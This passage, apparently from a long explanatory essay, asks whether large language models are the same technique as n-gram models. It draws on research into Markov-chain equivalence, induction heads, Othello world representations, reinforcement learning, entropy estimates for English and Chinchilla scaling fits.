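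People who think the technique is at an early stage see a gap this obvious as a sign of immaturity. But it may also mark a limit of the method, and the history of language models includes both cases. Developers reduced GPT-3's trouble with instructions and long reasoning by training the same kind of network further. N-gram models could not share evidence between similar words, and closing that gap took a different method, a neural network, though an optimist in 2001 could have expected improved n-gram models to close it.

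One way to tell the cases apart is to see what happens to a partial remedy as people put more into it. Word classes, the partial remedy for n-gram models, helped less as Goodman's training text grew. Training on human feedback, by contrast, became a standard part of building ever larger models. There is still little evidence about learning after release. Saved notes help, and they should help more as models get better at using them, but they leave the network unchanged. Changing the parameters is harder because training on new material can damage what a network has already learned, and a separate version for every user would be expensive. A company also has a good reason not to release a model that keeps changing, because people would soon be using a different model from the one it tested.

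The absence of lasting memory could be due to a technical limit, cost or caution, but only cost or caution would support the view that language models are at an early stage.

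## Is a large language model the same technique as an n-gram model?

The argument from age assumes that Markov's letter counts and the models of 2026 use the same technique. If they do, all the work since 1913 is part of that technique's history. But if neural language models are a different method for doing the same job, most of that work is not part of their history.

The two methods have the same goal, at least during pretraining. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an n-gram model would need no improvement if n could cover many pages and the corpus contained every reasonable sentence several times. With unlimited text, then, a perfect neural network and a table of counts would give the same probabilities. They differ in how they handle text they have never seen, which is nearly all text.

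### An LLM is a Markov chain, and so is almost everything else

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves the strictest claim of continuity, that any language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite window is equivalent to a Markov chain. Each state of the chain is one possible content of the window. For a model with two symbols, 0 and 1, and a window of up to three symbols, the chain has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. If the window holds 011 and the model writes a 0, the oldest symbol drops out and the new state is 110. The next state depends only on the present one, which is Markov's condition. The same construction for GPT-3 gives about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, but GPT-3 learned from only a few hundred billion tokens.

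The theorem is correct, but it is too general to show that LLMs and n-gram models are related techniques. It applies to an LLM even before training, when its output is gibberish. Any computer program with limited memory that chooses its next step partly at random is also a Markov chain over the possible contents of its memory.

What distinguishes the methods is how they fill in the table of transitions. In a test with the 14-state model, Zekri and colleagues used a sequence in which each new digit depends on whether the sum of the last three is even or odd. Counting has to observe each of the eight three-digit contexts separately. If the rule covered 30 digits instead, there would be more than a billion contexts to observe, though the rule would still fit in one sentence. (Whether training would find the rule is another matter.)

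For a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K, Zekri and colleagues report that counting needs on the order of T^K samples, while their bound for an LLM grows only in proportion to T. The comparison somewhat favors the LLM, because they assume that the model fits its training data perfectly and they average its error over texts that actually occur, whereas counting has to fill in the entire table.

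They also tested Gemma 2B, a small language model, on sequences of numbers from Markov chains and compared its predictions with predictions based on simple counts from the same sequences. The two did about equally well with three states, but Gemma did better with 700. The 700-state chain was a random walk, in which each number usually leads to one close to it, so learning what tends to follow 351 also helps a model predict what follows 352.

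*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tests the opposite case, in which the probabilities after each context are arbitrary, so learning them for one context doesn't help with another. Here Transformers did worse than counting. Neural networks therefore have no general advantage at learning sequences, but they do better when contexts resemble each other in useful ways, as in language.

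### How far counting gets with modern data

N-gram models stopped improving on corpora smaller than those used to train LLMs, which leaves open how well counting would work with as much text. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed five trillion tokens, about a third as many as Llama 3.1 405B learned from, and removed the limit on n. Their method finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the data and counts the tokens that follow it there.

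A table of all the counts would be too large to be practical, since even one limited to five-token sequences would take 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues instead sorted every position in the corpus by the text that starts there. This puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the computer can count them by finding only the first and the last.

The accuracy test used a smaller index of 360 billion tokens. The method correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in new human-written text, compared with 29% for a five-gram model using the same data. When it matched at least 15 tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names such as "Trinity College", but bad at recalling facts, such as when it had to produce the start of a name. Like any table of counts without smoothing, it gives zero probability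 to any token that never followed the matching passage.

Combining these counts with a neural model lowered perplexity by up to 73%, and the counts still helped a model with 70 billion parameters. If the network were simply a better n-gram model, the counts should have added little. This is only moderate evidence that the two techniques differ in kind, because combining two neural networks usually lowers perplexity too.

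N-gram models are also still used to speed up LLMs. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks several at once instead of generating each one from scratch. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) reports that large models accept far fewer predicted tokens from n-gram models than from small neural ones. However, n-gram predictions take so little computation that they can still save more time.

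### How much of an LLM is n-gram statistics

An LLM might use a neural network only to store n-gram statistics more compactly. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a small Transformer on children's stories and tried to reproduce its predictions with counting rules. Each rule looks at up to seven previous tokens and keeps, drops or ignores the identity of each one. After "Roxy loved to", for example, one rule counts what follows "loved to" in sentences that begin with any single word before it. The rule and the network both predict "play". (In the story, Roxy loved to climb.)

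The best rule had the same first choice as the network for 79% of the network's predictions on the stories, and for 68% of the predictions of a larger model trained on Wikipedia. Nguyen chose the best of several hundred rules for each prediction after seeing what the network had predicted, so these figures don't show that an LLM is mostly an n-gram model. A single rule, which always backs off to the longest matching context of up to seven tokens, matched the network's first choice only 57% of the time. The rules also don't explain how the network arrives at its choices, which sometimes match one rule and sometimes another. Nguyen calls his result a description and not an explanation, and thinks the best LLMs clearly go well beyond such rules, for instance when they write a rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

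In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) later studied the same question in models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at more than 1,400 points in their training. They tested how well three simple measures predicted the models' log-probabilities for words: how common the word is, its five-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. Early in training, these measures explained 86 to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. Later in training, they explained less, but still at least half, even for the largest models.

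During training, the models' predictions first resembled plain word frequencies, then two-word statistics, then the statistics of longer and longer sequences, moving away from the shorter ones along the way. Two non-Transformer designs went through the same phases. So a language model starts out behaving roughly like an n-gram model and then moves beyond it. Larger models move further from short n-grams than smaller ones do.

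The remaining half doesn't show that an LLM is half an n-gram model, because any good predictor will give common phrases a high probability. The effect of model size is more informative. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences, for each of which at least 100 people had supplied the next word. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people suggested words such as "hive", "swarm" and "wasp". The correlation between the models' predictions and five-gram scores fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. The larger models also ranked the human answers better. All these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the figures shouldn't be extrapolated to a frontier system, but among the models tested, the larger ones behaved less like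 n-gram models.

### Learning from the prompt

An ordinary n-gram model's table does not change as the model processes a document, unless engineers add a cache like Goodman's. Transformers develop something similar to a cache without anyone designing it, and they also do more than a cache does.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a mechanism that involves two attention operations, or heads, in different layers. Suppose a story introduces a character with the invented name "Brill Vantor" and later mentions "Brill" again. The first head has already recorded at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Vantor" is marked as preceded by "Brill". The second, called an induction head, finds that position and raises the predicted probability that "Vantor" comes next. The network can therefore predict "Vantor" even if the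 name never appeared in its training data. It has learned a procedure that works for any pair of tokens, whereas a table works only for the pairs stored in it.

Induction heads appeared early in training, just as the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of that improvement. Olsson and colleagues had mostly correlational evidence for large models, but they suggested that induction heads might account for most learning from the prompt in models of any size.

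Newer evidence contradicts part of this. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) instead tested whether 12 models could pick up a task from ten examples, which is what most people mean by learning from the prompt. They found that this ability depends mainly on another kind of head, which encodes the task as a vector. If the examples pair words with their opposites, for instance, the vector represents something like "give the opposite", and researchers can insert it into the network to get the same behavior without any examples. Disabling these function-vector heads badly hurt performance. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling only the induction heads that were not also function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling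 heads at random.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training, while none changed in the other direction. Earlier experiments that Michaelov and colleagues cite suggest that induction heads form only after a network has learned n-gram statistics. If this order is right, an LLM learns n-gram statistics early in training, then builds copying and later more abstract procedures on top of them. People who see continuity are right that LLMs contain the older method, but an account of n-gram models would leave out these later procedures.

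### A board and a rhyme

Learning to predict a sequence can also lead a network to represent whatever produced the sequence. The best-known test uses Othello, a board game in which a player places a disc and flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a GPT-style network trained only on transcripts of games, without the rules or a picture of the board. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the network had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move, and the version that most later work examines was trained on random legal moves. Predicting those moves depends on which moves are allowed, not on which are good.

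Counting move sequences does not work for predicting legal Othello moves beyond the opening, because there are far too many possible games to memorize. Whether a move is legal depends on the color of discs that may have been flipped several times. Researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input, to identify what was on each square, and could reconstruct the board this way. A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers directly. These changes shifted the network's predicted moves, according to *MetaOthello* (2026), which reviews this work. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

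How much the network understands about the board is less clear. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gave Othello models a little training on new tasks and tested whether they extrapolated as if they relied on the board position. The models made legal moves almost 100% of the time, but they did not extrapolate this way on the new tasks. The representation may therefore work well for predicting legal moves without being a general model of the game. This matters for claims about understanding, but much less for the comparison with n-gram models, which do not represent the board at all.

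Anthropic found something comparable in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a working language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025, traced how the model completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

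A large language model outputs one word at a time, but the computation behind each word can look ahead. A poet chooses the words in the middle of a line to suit its ending, so a network that works out the likely ending predicts those words better. Pretraining can therefore reward planning even though it only scores the next token. The evidence is limited because the researchers studied a simplified copy of the model's computation, and they reported that the method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they tested the rhyme example by intervening in the model itself, which makes it more convincing than a plausible diagram alone.

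### When the target is a reward

In all these examples, networks learned from sequences that somebody or something else had produced. Reinforcement learning removes that feature. Pretraining adjusts the parameters θ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\left[\sum_t \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1})\right]$$

an average over existing text. Reinforcement learning maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\left[r(y)\right]$$

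where the model itself writes the text y and r is the reward. In pretraining, a probability of 60% means that the next token is this one in about 60% of such texts. After reinforcement learning, it means that the model will choose this token 60% of the time, because such choices have tended to pay off.

These goals can conflict. Suppose that 60% of web pages answer a certain question correctly and 40% repeat a popular mistake. An ideal predictor of web pages gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and its average surprise is 0.97 bits. If reinforcement learning raises that probability to 0.99, the model becomes far more useful but much worse at predicting the web pages, and its average surprise on them rises to 2.67 bits.

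Such a model still assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the chain rule and the Markov-chain theorem still apply, and in that sense it remains a sequence model. But it is no longer trained to predict anything outside itself, so "sequence predictor" is a better description of how it produces text than of what it has learned to do.

There is a good argument on the other side. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained probabilities P₀, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible result is

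$$P^*(y) \propto P_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The reward only changes the probabilities of outputs that the pretrained model could already produce. If it multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 1,000, the success rate on a problem that the pretrained model solves 1% of the time rises to about 91%. A solution that had one chance in a billion still has only about one in a million. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, since practice on one problem changes parameters that the model also uses for others, and some training methods weaken or drop the penalty. We therefore need experiments to find out whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new.

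### Does the reward teach anything new?

In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, published the best-known evidence that it does not. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them.

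Suppose, for example, that a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and that training raises its chance on one to 90% but lowers its chance on the other to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only one. Yue's group concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions did extend that range.

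This measure can overstate the original model's ability. Many of these studies use an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue's group anticipated this and read some of the successful solutions. They also tested programming, where lucky guesses are much less likely. Xumeng Wen and colleagues responded in June 2025 by counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that standard, the trained model stayed ahead on recent competition problems however many attempts they allowed. But they used another language model to grade the reasoning, and it can make mistakes.

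*ProRL*, from a team at Nvidia in May 2025, challenged the conclusion more directly. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed in every attempt. It improved most where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics that the starting model already did well, the trained model scored lower when both had many attempts, much as Yue had found. The starting model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, so the experiment did not show what reward can add to pretraining alone.

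In September 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model learned to chain more than two, which it had never practiced. Next-token training on the same kind of problem did not have this effect. In this artificial setting, at least, training with rewards gave the model a general way to combine skills it already had.

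These results are fairly consistent. Short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, while longer or better-chosen training can produce new combinations. Yue's result therefore describes many models from early 2025 well, but it is not a general rule about reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and developers have since spent far more on this kind of training. If Yue's conclusion did hold in general, it would be a serious argument for continuity, because whatever limits pretraining would also limit the reward-trained models.

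### Which parts are old and which are new

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) lists four elements of LLMs that Schüle expects to last even if the Transformer doesn't: a probabilistic view of language, the representation of words as vectors, neural networks, and large scale. He notes that they come from different eras. N-gram models already took a probabilistic view of language, and Google's 2007 models also had scale, at least in data, but n-gram models had neither learned vectors nor neural networks. Schüle also considered later training a secondary adjustment that left the model's representation of language mostly unchanged. That was reasonable before reasoning models, but a list made today would have to include reward as a separate element.

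LLM developers also work on different problems than n-gram researchers did. Raffel (2023), in *A New Alchemy*, proposed that language-model development had become a subfield distinct from deep learning. Deep-learning researchers asked which network, objective and training algorithm to use. Language-model developers, he wrote, treat all three as basically fixed and assume that more computation will give better results. They ask how to get a model to do what they want, run it cheaply, stop it from doing harm and connect it to other software. None of these was a central problem for Goodman, who wanted better predictions for a speech recognizer.

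Raffel's essay supports both the early and the mature reading. The subfield was new in 2023, but it could exist only because its core design had settled. Raffel took its first teaching materials and its own conference as signs of maturity. He also assumed that the training objective was settled, but within a year reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had made it an open question again.

The task, the chain rule and the use of cross-entropy in pretraining are old. The method of generalizing from one text to another dates from 2000 at the earliest, attention in its present role from 2017, and large-scale training on checkable rewards from 2024. Enlarging an n-gram model would not have produced an LLM, although Jurafsky and Martin's description of an LLM as a much larger version of earlier models is true of what it outputs. N-gram models levelled off because they could not share evidence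 between similar words or use long contexts, and neither problem limits LLMs in the same way. The unpredictability of text is the only limit that certainly applies to both, and it limits pretraining much more directly than learning from rewards.

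## How much is left to gain from predicting text

A model's average surprise is easy to measure, but it is much harder to find the entropy of English, which is the lowest average any predictor could reach. People have been trying to estimate this limit since 1951.

### Estimates from people and machines

In the longer version of Shannon's guessing game, the volunteer keeps guessing each letter until one guess is right, and the experimenter writes down only the number of tries. An identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn those numbers back into the text. The text therefore can't contain more information than the numbers do. If q_i is the share of letters that took i tries, the entropy per letter H satisfies

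$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

Suppose a volunteer guesses 80% of letters on the first try, 10% on the second, 5% on the third and 5% on the fourth. Then the entropy H lies between 0.5 and 1.02 bits per letter. The range is wide because the number of tries doesn't show how sure the volunteer was. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists Shannon's own estimate, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter over sequences of 100 letters, along with later ones. The true entropy could be below even 0.6, because the formula for that figure assumes that the volunteer always tries the letters in order of their true probability. A better guesser could have lowered both figures.

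In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter instead. The player divides a stake among 27 symbols (the letters and the space), and the bank pays 27 times the amount placed on the right one. Someone who knows nothing breaks even. The better the player predicts, the faster the capital grows, so its growth shows how much probability the player gave to the right letters. Cover and King's estimate was 1.25 to 1.35 bits per letter. At 1.3 bits, the capital grows about elevenfold with every letter.

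In 1992, Peter Brown's group at IBM used a word trigram model instead of people to predict English text and got 1.75 bits per character. Large language models predict text much better, and researchers usually describe this task as compression. Arithmetic coding stores each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so the size of the compressed file is about the sum of these values over all the tokens. The receiver runs the same model to unpack the file.

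Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *LLMZip*, did this with LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. It needed 0.71 bits per character for a sample of Wikipedia text, while the best conventional compressor they cite needed 1.2 for the larger collection the sample came from. LLaMA had probably seen those articles in training, so they also tried a book that Project Gutenberg had released only that May, and got about 0.85. (Project Gutenberg mostly publishes old books, so even this text may have been online somewhere else.)

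| Estimate | Predictor | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | People guessing | Book, 27 symbols | 0.6–1.3 |
| Cover and King, 1978 | People betting | Book, 27 symbols | 1.25–1.35 |
| Peter Brown's group, 1992 | Word trigram model | Mixed English, all printable characters | 1.75 |
| Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B | Wikipedia, 27 symbols | 0.71 |
| Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B | Gutenberg book, 27 symbols | 0.85 |

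All of these figures except Shannon's 0.6 are upper bounds, because a real predictor can't do better than the ideal one. The fall from 1.75 to 0.71 therefore shows that predictors improved, but not how much further the figure can fall.

The estimates also measure somewhat different things. A random choice among 27 symbols carries 4.75 bits, while one among 93 carries 6.5. Leaving out capitals and punctuation removes some uncertainty, but it also removes clues and may put a model trained on normal text at a disadvantage. The kind of text also affects the estimate. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* lists estimates as high as 1.77 from other methods and samples, while *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) gives an upper bound of 0.99 for a collection of Wikipedia articles and says that technical writing usually has lower entropy than general English.

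Converting a model's surprise per token to bits per character requires an assumption about the average length of a token. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average surprise of 2.56 nats per token and calls this consistent with one bit per character. The result is 0.92 bits per character if tokens average four characters, but 1.23, about a third higher, if they average three.

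The main difficulty is context length, because the entropy of English may not have a single value. Shannon thought that it levelled off once a reader had seen about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested this in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, using four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. With 100 characters of web text as context, the models' entropy estimates were within Shannon's bounds. But the estimates kept falling slowly, with no sign of a plateau, up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested. Poetry was harder to predict, and its entropy did seem to level off. The web text results are consistent with an old conjecture that entropy per character goes to zero as the context grows, although the decline is much slower than the conjecture's first supporters would have expected. Scheibner and colleagues caution that the differences between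 genres may come partly from the models' training data.

Estimates in bits per word don't settle the matter either. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) concluded from the statistics of the text that the best models on the One Billion Word benchmark, then at 4.55 bits per word, were still at least 0.89 bits from the limit. A year later, Transformer-XL closed about 0.1 bits of that gap. For a much smaller newspaper corpus, the same approach gave a limit of 1.5 bits per word, less than half of the 3.66 it implied for the benchmark. Newspaper English can hardly differ that much between collections, but in a small corpus most long contexts occur only once, which makes the next word look more certain than it is.

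### The floor in the Chinchilla formula

Developers have another way to estimate the limit. They train many models of different sizes, fit a curve to the losses and work out where it levels off. The best-known curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

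$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The middle term is the loss from the network's limited size, and the last term is the loss from the limited amount of training text. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues say that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token.

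The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Chinchilla's loss would therefore be about 0.25 nats above the lowest possible loss. If that is right, 87% of its loss comes from the unpredictability of text, and no later model can remove that part.

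Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the color of its dot. The published constants fit these points badly, partly because Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the last term by about 13% for a typical run. Hoffmann's team also confirmed that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla they give 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97. The predicted loss hardly changes, but the floor is higher, so the gap shrinks to about 0.16 nats. The corrected constants also agree better with the rest of Hoffmann's paper. They imply that about 20 training tokens per parameter is best, which is what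 Chinchilla received, while the original constants imply about 70.

| Constants | Floor | Gap due to limited text | Whole gap for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without five outliers | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the outliers | 1.89 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

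Nobody has measured any of these floors. The largest models behind the fits had about 16 billion parameters, and the loss scale on Hoffmann's chart starts at 2.00 nats, above every floor in the table. Each floor is the loss the curve would approach if it kept the same shape forever. Over a limited range, a term that shrinks slowly looks much like a constant, so a small change in the fit can shift loss between that term and the floor. In the table, the part of the gap due to model size stays at about 0.08, but as the floor rises by 0.2, the part due to limited text falls from 0.16 to 0.04. The five outlier runs, which had very little text for their model size, are enough to move the floor from 1.82 to 1.89.

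The uncertainty hardly affects the formula's main use, which is to choose the best model for a given compute budget. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so developers look for the N and D that minimize L within that budget. The constant E does not affect where the minimum lies, so the formula can be useful for choosing N and D even if it predicts the limit of progress poorly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the derivation and shows that when α and β are nearly equal, developers should increase parameters and tokens in about the same proportion.

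Researchers have also tested how well the formula predicts runs outside the range it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to the runs that used less computing power, its predictions for the others got worse as the difference in computing power grew. *Skaling* (2026) reports that on one large set of runs, the formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The paper's own formula was clearly better close to the fitted data, but almost no better at the greatest distance. Estimating the floor requires extrapolating even further, to infinity.

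The floor also depends on the text and on the length of the model's context. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on C4, a collection of web pages, and its constants imply a floor of about 1.87. A longer context should lower the floor, if Scheibner and colleagues are right that surprise keeps falling as context grows. At four to five characters per token, the original and corrected floors come to roughly 0.5 to 0.65 bits per character, close to the bottom of Shannon's range. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates are too uncertain for one to confirm the other.

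### How much ability fits in a small gap

If the corrected fit is right, Chinchilla is within 0.16 nats per token of the best possible prediction. Over a thousand tokens, this adds up to 157 nats, so the ideal predictor would typically give the real text a probability about 10⁶⁸ times as high as Chinchilla does. Chinchilla could therefore lack a great deal of knowledge that would improve its predictions, though this could be mostly obscure names and dates.

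A small reduction in loss can come with much better test scores. Gopher, an earlier model, was trained with about as much computation as Chinchilla, but it had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as many training tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla only 0.026 nats below Gopher's, and the original formula predicts a gap of 0.057 nats. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, so Chinchilla made nearly a fifth fewer mistakes. On a reading test called RACE-h, it made more than a third fewer.

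The measured difference in prediction between Gopher and Chinchilla was also small. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles fell from 7.75 to 7.16, a drop of about 0.11 bits per word. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have included more of the test material, and they had also changed the training algorithm. Although Chinchilla was the better predictor, it did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

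By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's remaining gap is about six times as large as the improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla. A model with the size and amount of training data of Llama 3.1 405B would have a gap of 0.08 nats, or three times that improvement. (This is only an illustration, because Llama learned from different text divided into different tokens.) Nobody knows whether closing that gap would improve a model's abilities as much as the earlier improvement did, because that depends on which predictions make up the gap, which can't be determined from an average. If Gwern is right that the last bits are the deepest, closing the gap would improve abilities more than its size suggests.

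Language models passed humans at next-token prediction years ago, so human performance is a poor yardstick for how much is left to gain. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read web text one token at a time and guess the next. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. A model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant, and seven people who practiced for about five hours hardly improved.

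Some of this gap came from the unfamiliar tokens. It narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, although that selection may favor people in other ways. Models are also not quite trained to guess the most likely token, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which people judged which of two tokens was more probable and by how much. People again did worse than small versions of GPT-2. This result is less precise because it relies on 120 passages. People who understood the text could also score worse if they expressed their confidence badly.

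The same people could write better than GPT-2. Writing well requires finding only one good continuation, whereas predicting well requires assigning the right probability to every plausible one. A model can improve its predictions a lot by learning how common thousands of surnames are, but a reader would never notice that in its writing. This is a problem for any forecast that assumes a model with human-level loss is as capable as a person. Gwern's argument requires a network to match people on every passage, but a model can beat the human average by doing much better on the easy ones.

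Later training further weakens the link between loss and ability, because reinforcement learning can make a model more useful while making it worse at predicting web pages. The irreducible loss therefore does not directly limit how well a model can solve problems.

### Does human writing set a ceiling?

People write nearly all the text that models learn from, so a model that predicts this text may only become as capable as people are. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who writes about AI strategy, has made this case. He expects progress in the abilities that a model acquires by emulating what people write to slow down somewhere near the level of the best humans, and he thinks it is a mistake to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond that level. He considers these abilities an exception to the common argument that nothing is special about human ability, so a machine that is quickly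 approaching it will probably soon be far beyond it.

His claim covers only plain pretraining, and he expects that further training or software built around the models could take them past human ability. It also excludes skills that belong to the learning process itself, such as how well a network picks up patterns. The level in question is that of many people combined, because a model that emulates everyone's writing can combine a surgeon's knowledge with a lawyer's.

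In the 2023 essay "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that predicting text can require more than human ability. One of his examples is a list on the web that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote an entry such as "8051, 83, 97" only had to multiply, but someone who has read as far as "8051" has to factor it to know what comes next. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to do the factoring. Similarly, scientists find out the results of an experiment by doing it, while a predictor has to work them out from the description of the method. People also make mistakes without foreseeing them, but a perfect predictor would have to foresee them.

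Yudkowsky is right that an ideal predictor of human text would have to do harder things than people can, and Cotton-Barratt agrees. They disagree about what a real network will learn from the task. It won't learn to factor huge numbers. It will spread its probability over the possible digits of the factors, and no practical amount of training will change that. So the fact that a task rewards superhuman skill is only weak evidence that training on it will produce that skill. These digits add nothing to the entropy of the text, because the earlier text determines them, but every predictor that anyone can build will incur loss on them. A floor on loss that researchers extrapolate from the results of Transformers may therefore be higher than the true entropy.

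*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people it learned from. The researchers trained small Transformers on the written moves of online games, without showing them a board or the rules. They limited each model to games by players below a certain rating, so that they could compare its strength with that of the best player in its data. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500.

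They did so only when the researchers changed how the models chose their moves. Normally a model picks each move with the probability it predicts, so it blunders about as often as its teachers. A setting called temperature, τ, changes the probability of each move to

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the others divide equally among four different mistakes. At τ = 1 the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5 it does so 64% of the time, and as τ approaches zero it does so almost always. A low temperature in effect makes the model follow a vote among its teachers. Players who are each weaker than 1500 can together choose moves like a 1500 player's, as long as they make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfect imitator at τ = 1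 can never outperform its best teacher.

The third model learned from players rated up to 1500 and did not surpass them. The researchers think its data were not varied enough. In the positions they could compare, stronger players agreed more about which move to make, so a vote had fewer individual errors to correct. A vote doesn't help when most players make the same mistake.

The experiment therefore refutes the claim that a model can never outdo its best example, but it only slightly weakens Cotton-Barratt's claim. The gain was about 500 points with the weakest teachers, about 200 with better ones and nothing with the best. Gains seem to level off as the teachers improve, even though far stronger play is possible in this game. Zhang and colleagues say they found a way to remove errors but no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

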